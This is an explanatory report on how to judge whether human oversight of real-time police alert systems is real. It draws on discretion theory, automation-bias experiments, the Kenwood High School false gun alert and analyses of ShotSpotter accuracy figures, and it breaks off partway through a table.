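# Police officers acting on real-time algorithmic alerts: how to judge whether human oversight is real

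## Police discretion and the systems that send officers instructions

Software now sends messages to patrol officers in many cities, often within seconds of an event. For example, a network of microphones picks up a bang, and a dot appears on the map in the patrol car. A roadside camera reads a number plate that matches an entry on a list of stolen vehicles, and a tone sounds. Officially, the officer still decides what to do. Rick Smith, the chief executive of Axon, a large supplier of police technology, has described his company's product as "a tool to amplify human ability, not to replace human judgment", according to NPR's *Flock is catching flak* (2026).

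Anyone who has to approve, audit or rule on a system needs to know whether that description fits it. The answer depends partly on the software, but also on how much judgement officers exercised before they had it and on their department's rules for using it.

### Why patrol officers have discretion

Discretion is an officer's freedom to choose between lawful courses of action, including doing nothing. The standard account is *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), by the political scientist Michael Lipsky. He grouped police officers with teachers, social workers and lower-court judges as street-level bureaucrats (or street-level officers), public officials who deal with people directly and decide on the spot how a rule applies to them. Lipsky's central claim was that these decisions add up to policy. If a city bans drinking in parks and its patrol officers walk past the drinkers, the city's policy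 in practice is to tolerate them.

Lipsky argued that detailed law often increases officers' discretion. Statutes cover so much conduct that no officer could make an arrest for every infraction seen in a working day, so officers have to choose which ones to act on. Internal rules can grow so long and contradictory that supervisors enforce them selectively too. Other standards are loose by design. In the United States, an officer may briefly stop someone on reasonable suspicion, which means specific facts pointing to that person's involvement in crime. The officer is the first to decide whether that standard is met when, for example, a man hurries away from a corner.

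Police work is also hard to direct through instructions. Nobody can write a script for stepping into a hostile encounter, and Lipsky doubted that officers would go out on the street if somebody tried. Officers work in cars and on foot, away from their sergeants, who often learn of an encounter from the officer's own report. They never have enough time for all their calls, so they develop shortcuts, sorting people and confrontations into types and treating each type alike. Lipsky recognised that at their worst the results included favouritism and stereotyping.

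Managers have long tried to limit discretion, with mixed success. In 1968, to promote racial integration, the Boston Housing Authority told staff to offer applicants places only in the three housing projects with the most vacancies. Staff who wanted to keep steering favoured applicants elsewhere coached them on how to qualify as emergencies, while other applicants' files went missing. Police officers may likewise keep some discretion under a system that tells them where to go, since they still choose how fast to drive and how hard to look.

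### From the street to the screen to the system

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how computers changed this kind of work, with the Dutch student grants office as one example. Officials there once judged each applicant personally, and could award a girl less than a boy because she was able to sew her own clothes. In the mid-1960s the office began using computers, at first to store files and print letters. To automate each step, it had to standardise the step before. By the early 1980s officials were still formally responsible for every application, but in practice they "merely pressed a button" to accept the computer's decision.

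Bovens and Zouridis called this kind of agency a screen-level bureaucracy, where an official still handles the case but works through a program that has already settled most of it. In a system-level bureaucracy, no official handles routine cases. Dutch speeding enforcement came close to this. Before 1990, a patrol officer stopped the driver and might settle for a warning, depending on the impression the driver made. Afterwards, a camera photographed the plate, police staff entered the data, and a central agency's computer issued a fixed fine. An official with any power to judge the case saw it only if the driver appealed. The new law also removed a prosecutor's option to reduce the fine if a traffic sign was missing.

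An ordinary police call can take all three forms. Suppose someone fires a gun or sets off a firework on a residential street at night.

When a neighbour calls the police, a dispatcher radios the address to an officer. The officer may know that teenagers let off fireworks on that block every summer. She can knock on the caller's door, drive past slowly, or answer a more urgent call first.

In screen-level policing, where officers get their instructions from a computer system, sensors register a bang before anyone calls the police. The computer in a patrol officer's car shows a dot on a map, the word "gunfire" and a priority code. She goes because the dispatch system has assigned her, and she closes the call by choosing an outcome from a menu. She still decides whom to question or stop, but she arrives believing that there was a shooting and that it happened at the place marked on the map.

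At system level, the software responds to a detection by sending the nearest car or drone, turning the cameras, searching for license plates leaving the area and opening a report. A person examines the case only if something goes wrong. Much of the discretion has passed to whoever chose the settings, such as how closely a sound must resemble a gunshot before the system reacts. Bovens and Zouridis regarded these system designers as the new policy makers.

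They left open whether policing would follow the same path, and there is good reason to doubt it. Automation suits laws of the form "if the speed exceeds the limit, then the fine is so much". Judging whether a person on a dark street is a suspect, a victim or a bystander is a different kind of task. For street patrol, the screen-level version matters most at present. It is also the hardest to assess from outside, because a human is visibly present but may not be deciding anything.

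### The systems in use in late 2026

Gunshot detection systems, such as the widely used ShotSpotter, estimate where a shot came from by comparing signals from several acoustic sensors. The sensors are mostly in areas with high recorded crime. Dispatch software records emergency calls, gives each a type and a priority, helps assign a car and displays the call-taker's notes to the officers on their way.

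Plate readers photograph passing vehicles, convert the plates to text and compare them with lists. Police Magazine, a trade publication, describes live alerts for stolen, wanted or suspect vehicles. Face matching compares a face in an image with stored photographs and returns the most likely candidates. Body-camera analytics software analyses the sound or video from officers' cameras, usually after an encounter but, on some Axon cameras, during it.

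A real-time crime centre is a police control room that combines live cameras, sensors and databases and passes information to officers. New York City opened the first in 2005, according to the trade site Police1. There is no verified count of these centres, though one Police1 article cites an estimate that around 300 American agencies have one. Axon sells software called Fusus for these centres. It draws on body cameras, emergency dispatch, gunshot detectors, plate readers and the cameras of businesses that opt in. Just over 100 agencies used Fusus in 2024, and NPR reports that Axon says the number has since more than doubled.

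Real-time crime centres differ in how much they do without being asked. The centre in Scottsdale, Arizona, acts only after an emergency dispatch or a request from an officer, according to Thomson Reuters. In July 2026 the Police Executive Research Forum (PERF), a membership organisation for police leaders, brought together about 35 officials from agencies with established centres. PERF's *Real-time crime centers are transforming policing* (2026) reports that officers or civilian analysts still lead most of the work, but some agencies have begun to automate parts of it.

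### What departments gain

Speed is the most obvious attraction. According to PERF, Las Vegas police have used gunshot detection through their crime centre to cut response times to shootings from six minutes to two. Those four minutes may decide whether a victim survives. Gunshot detection also alerts police to shootings that nobody reports. The stated aim of the Baltimore Police Department's draft policy, *ShotSpotter Gunshot Detection Service* (2024), is for officers to respond to all detected gunfire in the coverage area "without awaiting a call for service".

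These systems also help by searching faster than people can. Scottsdale's centre used plate readers, traffic cameras, a shopping mall's cameras and a drone to find a man wanted for two stabbings, who was also wanted for a murder in Manhattan. An Atlanta officer who had the city's crime-centre app on their phone found a missing 74-year-old with dementia. Police officials chose these success stories to tell one another, and the officials at the PERF meeting agreed that a centre's effect on crime is hard to evaluate rigorously. The Las Vegas figure measures arrival times, not lives saved or cases solved.

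Automation can also make decisions fairer, which defenders of human judgement should take seriously. The head of the Dutch grants office once looked out of the window, saw a student arrive by car and concluded that the student could pay for his own education. Bovens and Zouridis observed that a program cannot do this. Likewise, a plate reader compares every passing plate with the same list, whoever is driving, while an officer acting on a hunch may pick out drivers by age or race. This makes policing less arbitrary, but people still decide which neighbourhoods get the sensors and which plates go on the list.

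### Information, alerts, recommendations and directives

Messages that look alike on a screen can leave an officer with very different amounts of choice. A useful way to sort them is by the consequences the officer faces for not following them.

| Kind of message | Example | Cost of not following it |
|---|---|---|
| Information | A crime-centre analyst answers an officer's question about a car's owner | None, since nobody expects any particular action |
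| Alert: the system may have detected something that needs attention | A tone signals that a passing plate is on a stolen-vehicle list | The officer may miss a crime and face questions later |
| Recommendation | Dispatch software proposes a particular car for a call | Someone may have to explain the different choice |
| Directive: the department expects the officer to act | An order to go to an address at once | The officer has disobeyed and risks discipline |

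The wording on the screen does not settle whether a message is an alert or a directive. Without any change to the software, a dispatcher can turn an alert into a directive by assigning a car to it, and a department can do so for every alert by adding one sentence to its manual.

ShotSpotter is a useful example because many police departments have written rules for it. Under the Minneapolis Police Department's *ShotSpotter Calls (SPOTS)* (2007), the dispatch centre sends the closest available squad, and officers "shall immediately respond to the event location". The Detroit Police Department's *Gunshot Detection System* (2023) assigns the run to a dedicated unit, which "shall respond" if it is available. The Cincinnati Police Department treats every ShotSpotter run as a priority run. In all three cities, officers who doubt an alert have no evident right to stay away.

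Departments also differ in how urgently they treat alerts. The Milwaukee Police Department's *ShotSpotter Gunshot Location System* assigns them priority one, even those labeled only as "possible" gunfire. The Little Rock Police Department's *ShotSpotter* order assigns them priority two, as did Durham's *General Order 4086*. Each city has its own scale, so the numbers can't be compared without the local definitions. Little Rock requires officers assigned near the coverage area to monitor the alerts throughout their shift, while Durham let officers decide whether to monitor them on their own phones.

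These rules all concern travelling to the scene. A department can set quite different rules for what officers may do when they arrive. Under the Cleveland Division of Police's *Gunshot Detection System* order, an alert alone does not provide probable cause, the standard that American law generally requires for an arrest or a search. Officers need further evidence before they stop a vehicle because of an alert, search it, or enter a backyard or a home to look for suspects. The same alert can therefore require officers to attend but be only one piece of information in deciding what to do once they arrive. Anyone reviewing a system needs the department's orders and dispatch rules as well as the vendor's manual, and has to examine each decision separately.

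### Automation bias

The formal freedom to disagree with a machine matters little if people rarely use it. People show automation bias when they follow an automated cue, or miss something the system did not flag, because they did not check other evidence. The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured this bias in a simulated-flight experiment published in 1999.

Researchers tested 80 students on a basic flight simulator. Each student kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick while watching four gauges and a map, and had to press the correct button whenever a gauge entered a red zone or the aircraft passed a marker. There were 100 of these events over eight trials. Half the students also had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The researchers told these students that the aid could make mistakes and that the gauges and the map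 were always right. Aviation Today's *Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) summarises the results, and Skitka's NASA report, *Automation*, gives them in detail.

On six events the aid failed to prompt students when it should have. Students who had the aid missed 41% of these events, and students without it missed 3%. Psychologists call it an omission error when a person overlooks something because the machine did not flag it. On six other events the aid gave a false prompt that the instruments plainly contradicted, and students followed 65% of those prompts. Acting on a wrong cue is a commission error. Only one student followed none of the six false prompts, and nearly a quarter followed all of them.

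The students put the aid's reliability at about 81% when it was 94%, and followed it anyway, so overconfidence in the aid does not explain this. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the monitoring made more errors of both kinds. Overall performance still improved, with about 89 correct responses out of 100, compared with 84 without the aid. A system may thus improve a department's average results while also leading officers into errors they would not have made on their own.

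In a follow-up experiment with 144 students, commission errors, in which users follow a false prompt, did not fall when a second person shared the monitoring, when users were instructed to verify each prompt, or when the word "Verify" appeared on the screen. Many police policies rely on telling officers to verify alerts, which means checking them against evidence that does not come from the system that produced them. Explicit training about automation bias reduced commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but users still followed more than two in five false prompts.

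In a related simulation, virtually all the professional pilots shut down an engine after a false fire warning, although they had five other indicators to consult. Afterwards, the same pilots said that such a warning was not enough on its own to diagnose a fire. Aviation Today remarked on this discrepancy, which suggests that interviews may be an unreliable way for auditors to find out whether officers check their alerts.

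The students in the flight simulator had perfect instruments a few centimeters from the aid's messages, while a police officer may have to walk into a dark yard to check an alert. Officers could therefore verify less often than the students did, though they also have experience and a personal stake in getting it right, which the students lacked. Researchers have since studied newer systems, and *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviews 35 studies of automation bias. Experiments on police officers and civil servants have produced more mixed results than those in the flight simulator. Some suggest selective adherence, which means following a system's advice mainly when it agrees with what one already believed.

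### Nominal oversight

The main test of oversight in any of these systems is whether the officer would act differently if the alert were wrong. If not, the oversight is nominal, even though the officer formally makes the decision. The Dutch grants official with the button probably provides only nominal oversight.

Officers who follow nearly every alert may still be exercising real oversight, because a careful officer will follow nearly all of a system's alerts if nearly all of them are correct. Oversight is better judged by comparing the share of correct alerts on which officers act with the share of wrong alerts on which they take the same action. If the two shares are equal, the officers are adding nothing. In the flight experiment, the students responded correctly to about 94% of the events on which the aid was right and followed 65% of its false prompts, so their oversight was weak but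 more than nominal.

How much this matters depends on the system's precision, the share of its alerts that are correct. At a precision of 80%, 20 of every 100 alerts are wrong. If officers act on every alert, 20% of their actions are mistaken, the same as if the software had acted alone. If they tell correct alerts from wrong ones as well as the students did, they act on about 75 correct alerts and 13 wrong ones, and the share of mistaken actions falls to about 15%. To do better, they need an independent way to check alerts and permission to override, that is, to decide against doing what an alert or recommendation calls for.

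The comparison only makes sense for a specific action. An officer who drives to every gunshot alert does the same thing whether the alert is right or wrong, and a city may want that, because nobody can tell from a distance whether someone is wounded. That reason doesn't justify also detaining the first person in sight every time. Alert records can reveal only errors of commission, in which an officer acts on a wrong alert. They don't include shootings that the sensors missed and that an officer watching the screen drove past.

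## Tracing an alert from the sensor to the officer

An officer who acts on an alert is often the last of several people to handle it. By then somebody may have checked it, shortened it or passed it on by telephone, and the officer may not know how it began. Before judging anyone's oversight, a reviewer therefore has to list every link between the detection and the action on the street. For each link, the reviewer should record:

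- who or what handles the alert
- what they can see at that moment
- how long they have
- whether they can stop it
- whether a cancellation reaches everyone the alert reached.

Reviewers can start with the written procedure, but people in a hurry use whatever phone number they have. Reviewers therefore also need timestamped records, including the vendor's log, texts and calls, the dispatch record and any body-camera footage. A false alarm at a Maryland school shows why they need these records. Staff caught the mistake within two minutes, but armed officers came anyway.

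### Kenwood High School, 20 October 2025

Taki Allen, 16, had been eating Doritos and was waiting with friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County for a ride home from football practice. The school's Omnilert system, which searches camera footage for objects resembling firearms, flagged him as possibly holding a gun. About twenty minutes later, police officers arrived and pointed their guns at the teenagers. They handcuffed Allen, searched him and found no weapon. He later said he first wondered whether he was about to die, according to Tsui and Sottile in *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun by school's AI*.

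The official times come from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), a joint statement with the county police and Councilman Julian Jones. Omnilert issued the alert at 7:04 pm. Between 7:05 and 7:06, three people reviewed and cancelled it: the district's executive director of school safety, a school safety manager and a Maryland Safe Schools facilitator with the county police. At 7:17 the principal, Kate Smith, reported the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school. Because it was after school hours, that officer called the local precinct. The first patrol officer arrived at 7:23.

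Accounts of the evening differ in places. An early report in The Baltimore Banner put the cancellation after the search, but the district and the students' lawyers, who are suing it, agree that officials cancelled the alert before police went out. The lawyers also say that officers handcuffed and searched all four teenagers, whereas the Banner report has officers detaining the whole group and searching one.

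### The links at Kenwood

Omnilert's monitoring staff checked the alert before the district's safety staff did. The district's statement describes only the second check, so a reviewer relying on it alone would have missed the first. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) explains that Omnilert's staff review alerts that meet a set threshold before school security personnel receive them. A company spokesman told The Baltimore Banner that the staff looked at the image that night, judged that it closely resembled a gun, and forwarded it within seconds with a short video and the camera's location.

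| Who handled it | When | What they had | Could they stop it? | Did they know of the cancellation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omnilert's monitoring staff | Within seconds of detection | The flagged image | Yes, but they forwarded it | It came after their decision |
| Two district safety officials and a police facilitator | 7:05–7:06 | The image, a short video and the location | Yes, and they cancelled it | They made it |
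| The principal | Up to 7:17 | A text message linking to the video | She had no formal role in the review, but could decide not to report it | It reached her phone, but she did not notice it |
| The school resource officer | 7:17 | The principal's report | Probably, by checking with safety staff first | Apparently not |
| The local precinct | Between 7:17 and 7:23 | The resource officer's call | Probably, by checking before sending anyone | Apparently not |
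| Patrol officers | From 7:23 | A report of a suspicious person with a weapon | They could choose how to approach | Apparently not |

Omnilert's staff and the district's reviewers both counted as human verification, and they reached opposite conclusions about the same incident. The district's reviewers were right. They also met the test of real oversight, because they treated a wrong alert differently from a correct one, but their judgement had no effect on what happened outside the school.

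### Where the chain failed

The first failure was in communication between the reviewers and the principal. The Baltimore Banner reported the findings of an investigation by Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education. Smith had opened the alert as a text message, followed the link to the video and paused it to enlarge the picture. Investigators concluded that someone zooming in on a phone could overlook the text announcing the cancellation. Smith said she had also tried to contact safety staff. She noticed the cancellation only after police told her they had cleared the school grounds.

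The message had therefore reached the right phone, and a delivery log would have shown nothing wrong. Smith saw a possible gun at her own school and treated her copy of the alert as a call to act. Eleven minutes passed between the cancellation and her report, which was enough time for somebody to call her. But the district had sent her copy only "for awareness", so the reviewers had no particular reason to think she would act on it.

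A second failure occurred inside the police department. One of the three people who cancelled the alert worked with the county police, and the inspector general found that ten of the fifteen people who received the original notification were police staff. Part of the department therefore knew that the alert was false before the precinct took the call, but nobody appears to have connected the cancellation with the call. This matters for any finding about the principal. Public Justice Center (2025), a legal advocacy group, demanded her dismissal if warranted. The evening would probably have ended quietly if she had seen the cancellation, but the police also had the means to catch her mistake.

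The department told a local station that the alert reached patrol officers as "a report of a suspicious person with a weapon". Those words suggest that somebody had seen a weapon. They leave out that software had flagged a possible weapon in camera footage and that safety staff had already rejected that possibility. The principal's call also looked like a separate report, but it passed on the original alert by telephone. Because it was based on the same footage, it didn't verify the alert.

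WMAR-2 News' *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert that falsely identified* describes the officers huddling over the picture after the search, when several concluded that it looked more like a bag than a weapon. One officer said on camera that "AI is not the best." The officers were able to spot the error, but they had already drawn their guns by then. An auditor would want to know when the picture first reached them, and then either why nobody looked at it on the way or why a precinct sent armed officers without the only evidence there was.

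Until the search, the officers had no information that would have let them tell a real gun from a bag of Doritos. They could still choose their distance, their cover and whether to aim their weapons, but their oversight of the decision to treat the teenagers as armed was nominal.

### Cancelling an alert and recalling a response

Cancelling an alert changes its status in the system that issued it. To recall the response, someone must also reach the people who are acting on the alert, or are about to, and get them to stop. The district's procedure relied on cancellation to do both. Its safety staff would call the police if they validated an alert, and nothing further would happen if they cancelled it.

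That works only if everyone who can start a response waits for the reviewers. At Kenwood, fifteen people received the notification, and any of them could phone for help. When the reviewers cancelled the alert at 7:06, there was no police response to recall, which probably explains why nobody warned the precinct. The response began eleven minutes later, through a channel outside the Omnilert system.

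To be able to recall a response, a department needs to know who received the alert and whether each recipient has seen the cancellation. It also needs someone responsible for telling dispatch, and a way for dispatchers to match an incoming call to an alert that reviewers have already rejected. Calling the police about every cancelled alert would be impractical in a district that has had thousands of them since 2023. A shared log that the precinct could search when a school calls would be easier.

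Dispatchers cannot safely ignore a call just because it follows a cancelled alert, since the caller may have seen a real gun. But they can ask whether the caller saw the weapon or is passing on a notification. At Kenwood, that question would have exposed the problem if somebody had asked the principal or the resource officer had passed on her answer.

The district's review matters because fewer than 1% of its Omnilert alerts required anyone to notify the police, according to the inspector general's figures. Anyone who bypasses the reviewers is therefore acting on alerts of which nearly all need no police. Alerts that get through to the police can still be wrong. The AI Incident Database lists a 2025 case at Parkville High, in the same county, where police responded to an AI system's report of a possible gun and found no threat.

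According to Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Lawyers' Committee Files Lawsuit on Behalf of Black Students Detained and Searched* (2026), Omnilert told Kenwood there was a 90% probability of a gun. If so, that figure was for a single detection, while the inspector general's figure describes what people decided about all the alerts together. Both figures can be accurate, and some of the alerts that needed no police may have correctly picked out something like a toy gun. But a principal who reads "90%" on her phone will naturally think that an armed response is probably necessary, and the district's experience suggested that it probably wasn't.

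Charles County, also in Maryland, uses the same system with fewer steps. Its alerts go only to the security team, which reviews them before involving the police. "Principals are not security experts," the district's safety director, Jason Stoddard, told the *Banner*, but the team can still draw on what a principal knows by sending a picture of the student and asking who it is. Stoddard said the district had had no false positives, though that is his own account, and Baltimore County has far more students. The drawback is that if the gun is real, the people inside the building may hear about it later, so the security team has to be reachable whenever the cameras are running.

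### Whether the system worked as intended

Superintendent Myriam Rogers called the incident "truly unfortunate" but argued that the program had done its job by raising an alert for humans to examine. The company, Omnilert, also expressed regret and said that "the process functioned as intended: to prioritize safety and awareness through rapid human verification".

Rogers's description is fair for the two minutes from 7:04 to 7:06, but it does not cover the next seventeen minutes. Omnilert's statement is harder to accept even for the opening seconds, because its own staff had verified the image as a gun. The company's spokesman maintained that the image still looked like a gun to most people, and blamed the lighting, the colouring of the bag and the way Allen held it. Allen, who saw the image, said it looked like a bag of chips. Omnilert declined to release it, citing its privacy policy, so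 outsiders cannot judge for themselves. When someone says a system worked as intended, it helps to ask which links in the chain they mean.

The police said that officers had "responded appropriately and proportionally based on the information provided at the time". That may be a reasonable defence of the individual officers, but it is a weaker defence of the department, because some of its staff had better information than the department gave those officers.

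Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, objected that nothing had justified pointing eight guns at a 16-year-old. He also suspected racial bias, both in the software's alert about his grandson, who is Black, and in the principal's decision to report it. The inspector general found no bias in the alert because the software analyzes objects and does not take race or gender into account. Investigators said the position and angle of Allen's hand had triggered the alert, rather than the bag itself. This is evidence about how the software is meant to work, but software that takes no account of race could still make more mistakes about some groups of students. Finding out would require comparing false-alert rates between groups. The inspector general's finding also doesn't settle Davis's question about whether the principal would have called the police on white students.

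Two county councilmen, Izzy Patoka and Julian Jones, asked for a review of the procedures. Jones, a former fire chief, told The Baltimore Banner that when something goes badly wrong "you have multiple failure points". His description fits the chain of events at Kenwood. A week later, in the joint statement, he commended the schools and the police for their response and agreed with them on annual retraining.

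### What the reviews changed

The district concluded in its internal review that staff needed to follow the existing protocols. It promised reminders about Omnilert notifications in annual safety training and told administrators to take any concerns to the executive director of school safety or the executive director of schools. The police would remind resource officers of their after-hours procedures.

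Retraining may not be enough. Smith had already tried to contact safety staff, so telling future principals to do so will help only if somebody answers. According to the *Banner*, even the district's spokeswoman first said that Smith had followed the protocol by alerting the resource officer, and later clarified that administrators should work directly with central security staff. The district told the inspector general that it had trained administrators before switching the system on, but it supplied no attendance logs, and investigators could not verify the claim.

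In November 2025, the inspector general went somewhat further, recommending that the district reconsider how many people receive alerts and that staff use the Omnilert app instead of text messages, so that everyone sees an alert in the same format. The inspector general also recommended training executive staff and the police twice a year. The district said it would adopt the recommendations and had already retrained all administrators and its police partners. The first two recommendations address the failure on the principal's phone. As the *Banner* reports them, none of the recommendations would let a precinct check whether reviewers had cancelled an alert.

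In January 2026, Baltimore City Council members held a hearing on gun detection by Omnilert and another company, Evolv, according to The Kansas City Defender. On 17 November, Allen and three other students sued Omnilert, the county, its board of education, and individual school and police officials. They allege an unlawful stop and search by the police, inadequate procedures in the schools and negligence by the company. The court has yet to rule on where the process failed or on the separate question of who should bear the blame.

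The complaint accuses school officials of using the technology with "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts" (quoted in Griffith, 2026, *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips for*). The district maintains that it had protocols and that staff failed to follow them. Both sides may be partly right. The procedure for rejecting false alerts worked, but there seems to have been no reliable procedure for what to do after an alert was rejected. The students want damages and a court order. According to Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert* page, the order would bar the county and its schools from using this or similar systems until they have adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff.

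### Signs that a human check is in the wrong place

A competent reviewer can't prevent a mistaken response from the wrong point in the chain. The records should reveal each of these problems.

| Sign | What to compare or ask | At Kenwood |
|---|---|---|
| The check comes after dispatch | The time of the reviewer's decision and the time police were told to go | No. Reviewers cancelled the alert 11 minutes before the principal reported it |
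| The reviewer sees only the image the system chose | Whether the reviewer can open other camera views or speak to someone at the scene | Partly. Reviewers also had a short video and the location, and they reached the right answer |
| The result travels by a different channel from the alert | Whether everyone who received the alert, or heard of it second-hand, also learned of the cancellation | Yes. The alert passed from text message to telephone to patrol officers, while the cancellation went out only as a notification |

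## Working out how often a gunshot alert is right

An officer's judgement matters most when an alert is wrong, so anyone assessing oversight needs to know roughly how often that happens. At Kenwood, a search showed within minutes whether the alert was right. After a gunshot alert, though, officers usually search the area, find nothing and leave, and nobody ever learns whether the noise was a gun or a firework. Officers therefore have little chance to learn from experience how far to trust the system. Their department can't sort past alerts into right and wrong ones either, so it has to estimate how often the system is wrong.

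### From a bang to a message on a phone

ShotSpotter's sensors are microphones on buildings and street lights, and its software locates a bang by comparing when the sound reaches each one. Sound travels about 340 metres a second. If a bang reaches one microphone half a second before another, its source is about 170 metres closer to the first, which places it on a curve on the map. A third microphone gives a second curve, and the source should lie where the two cross.

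The software also classifies the sound. Mares, Murphy and Maier write in *FY21*, their 2026 evaluation of ShotSpotter in St. Louis, that requiring several sensors to pick up a sound excludes many fireworks and car backfires, which don't carry as far as gunfire. Police there received 68,010 alerts between January 2021 and September 2025, and the system dismissed another 168,554 sounds. Some of the dismissed sounds were probably shootings. The evaluators found a matching alert for 65% of outdoor homicides in the zones they checked, and a matching dismissed sound for another 13%. A lower threshold for alerts would catch more of these shootings but would also send officers to more fireworks.

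Next, an employee at the company's review centre examines the recording, the shape of the sound wave and the number of sensors involved, and confirms or changes the classification. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department’s Oversight*, released in 2024, describes how the alert then enters the police department's software, which routes it to the right precinct and to officers' phones. The alert includes the number of shots and whether the company suspects several shooters or an automatic weapon. The audit reports that in June 2023, alerts took an average of 43 seconds to reach the police, who took another 50 seconds to dispatch a car and three minutes to arrive.

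The officer receives the conclusion of somebody who had less than a minute to reach it. Police may also receive the recording, but replaying it does not verify the alert, because the alert was based on that same recording.

### Why accuracy figures disagree

New York police responded to 940 ShotSpotter alerts in June 2023. They confirmed 122 (13%) as shootings and classed 47 (5%) as unfounded, meaning they attributed the noise to something else, such as firecrackers. The remaining 771 (82%) were unconfirmed. If all the unconfirmed alerts were false, the system's precision was 13%. If they were all gunfire, it was 95%. Most of the argument over ShotSpotter's accuracy is about how to count unconfirmed alerts.

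ShotSpotter has advertised an accuracy rate of 97%. *Thinking Through the ShotSpotter Debate*, VerBruggen's October 2025 review for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, traces a figure above 97% to an analysis that ShotSpotter commissioned. That analysis relied on errors reported by the company's customers. A police department can report a false alert only if it discovers what made the noise. When officers find an empty street, they have no error to report, so the alert counts as correct. A rate calculated this way will almost always be too high.

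In field tests, people fire guns near the sensors and count how many shots the system detects. VerBruggen lists results from 70% in St. Louis to over 99% in Charleston. These rates don't measure how often an alert is right, because a system that detects every shot could also send officers to every firework.

New York's contract has the same gap. It requires a score of at least 90% on this formula:

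alerts sent ÷ (alerts sent + shootings missed + shootings wrongly dismissed)

False alerts raise the company's score. In February 2022, the company sent 105 alerts in Manhattan, missed 25 shootings and wrongly dismissed five, for a score of 78%. Another 165 alerts would have raised it to 90%, even if firecrackers had caused all of them. Nobody has shown that the company inflated its alerts, but a city that pays by this formula gives it no financial reason to send fewer false ones.

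### Estimating precision from the confirmed share

The confirmed share, by contrast, is usually lower than the system's precision, because officers can fail to find evidence of a real shooting. The shooter may have used a revolver, which keeps its spent casings, or picked the casings up. Officers may also miss a single casing in long grass at night. A simple formula shows how much lower the confirmed share is.

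Let g be the share of alerts that are real gunfire, which is the precision. Let e be the chance that officers find evidence when the gunfire is real, and c the share of all alerts that they confirm. If officers never confirm a false alert, then c = g × e, and so:

g = c/e

Suppose officers confirm 10% of alerts. If they find evidence of 30% of real shootings, g is 0.10/0.30, so about a third of the alerts are real. If they find evidence of 80%, g is 0.10/0.80, so one alert in eight is real. These values of e are illustrative, since no department appears to have measured its own. With 10% of alerts confirmed, most alerts would be real only if officers found evidence of fewer than one in five real shootings.

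The formula's assumption that no false alerts are confirmed can also fail. New York counts an alert as confirmed if there is a matching 911 call reporting a shooting, and 89 of the 122 confirmed alerts in June 2023 had such a call. A neighbour who mistakes a firework for a gun can therefore help to confirm a false alert. Officers may also confirm one because they find casings from an earlier shooting. If a share f of false alerts is confirmed, the formula becomes g = (c − f)/(e − f). With c at 0.10, e at 0.3 and f at only 0.03, the estimate of g falls from 33% to 26%.

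New York's police department objected that confirmed shootings were a poor measure of the system, partly because investigators may find evidence later. The objection is fair, but the department did not track later confirmations, so it could not say how much difference they made. The confirmed share ranged from 8% to 20% in the eight months that the auditors examined, which they had not chosen at random.

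### Comparing alerts with 911 calls

One way around the problem is to compare alerts with another source of reports that officers investigate in the same way. *Evaluation of Durham's ShotSpotter Installation* (Cook and Soliman, 2024) makes this comparison for a year-long trial in three square miles of Durham, North Carolina. Police sent two cars to every report of gunfire, whether it came from a sensor or a resident.

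The trial area had 1,447 reports. Officers confirmed 16.3% of all ShotSpotter alerts, but that rate depended heavily on whether someone had also called 911.

| Source of the report | Number | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| ShotSpotter alert only | 825 | 8.8% |
| 911 call only | 408 | 27.7% |
| Both | 214 | 44.9% |

Most residents' calls also led to no confirmed gunfire, so some of the low confirmed share would be expected however gunfire was reported. But alerts without a call were right about a third as often as calls without an alert, assuming officers were equally likely to find evidence of real gunfire in both cases.

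Shootings that people reported to 911 were probably more likely to leave evidence, because people call more readily about serious ones. Leaving out every case with a wounded victim narrows the gap to 8.6% for alerts alone and 22.8% for calls alone. Some of those calls may also have been about shots fired indoors, where the sensors don't work well and casings are easier to find. The comparison suggests that an alert without a 911 call is less reliable than a call, but it doesn't show by how much.

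Alerts with more shots were also more likely to produce evidence. Alerts for one or two shots made up 60% of all alerts but only 30% of those that officers confirmed, perhaps because a single bang is more often a firework, or because one casing is harder to find than ten. The reason matters less for setting priorities. Cook and Soliman suggested that Durham could give one- and two-shot alerts a lower priority unless somebody also called 911.

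### Searching a second time

The best evidence that many unconfirmed alerts are real comes from St. Louis. Mares and colleagues combined alerts from the same event, which left 50,371 incidents. The first officers to respond found evidence of a crime in 3,062 of them (6.08%). Police searched again in 16,729 cases where the first visit had found nothing, and they found evidence in 3,713 of these (22.2%), mostly shell casings and other ballistic material. More than a fifth of the alerts they rechecked therefore seem to have been gunfire, though some of the casings may have been older.

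The evaluation reports, as its main result, that 28.28% of ShotSpotter incidents yielded evidence. The evaluators got this figure by wrongly adding 6.08%, a share of all incidents, to 22.20%, a share of the follow-up searches. Adding the counts instead gives 6,775 out of 50,371 incidents, or about 13%, even if every successful search concerned a different incident.

Around 28% would be a reasonable guess at how often police would find evidence of gunfire if they searched twice after every alert. If the searches they made were typical, the total would be about 27%, and the first officers on the scene would have found evidence of fewer than one in four real shootings. But police probably searched the more promising places first. When they searched more often from 2023, a smaller proportion of searches succeeded.

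Success also varied between neighbourhoods, from 33% of searches in the Ville to 8% in Southside. The system may perform differently in different places, or some places may be harder to search. A citywide average doesn't show an officer the success rate in the neighbourhood where they work.

Two of the three evaluators worked for the St. Louis police. The evaluators concluded that the system "produces few false positives", but their data cannot establish this, because 78% of the follow-up searches also found nothing. They are right that a lack of evidence does not prove an alert false, but it leaves the alert unconfirmed.

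The next table applies the formula to all three cities. The last two columns are illustrative and don't account for the possibility that officers confirmed false alerts.

| City | What counted as confirmation | Confirmed share | Precision if e = 0.3 | Precision if e = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, June 2023 | Physical evidence, video, a victim, a witness, an arrest or a 911 call | 13% | 43% | 16% |
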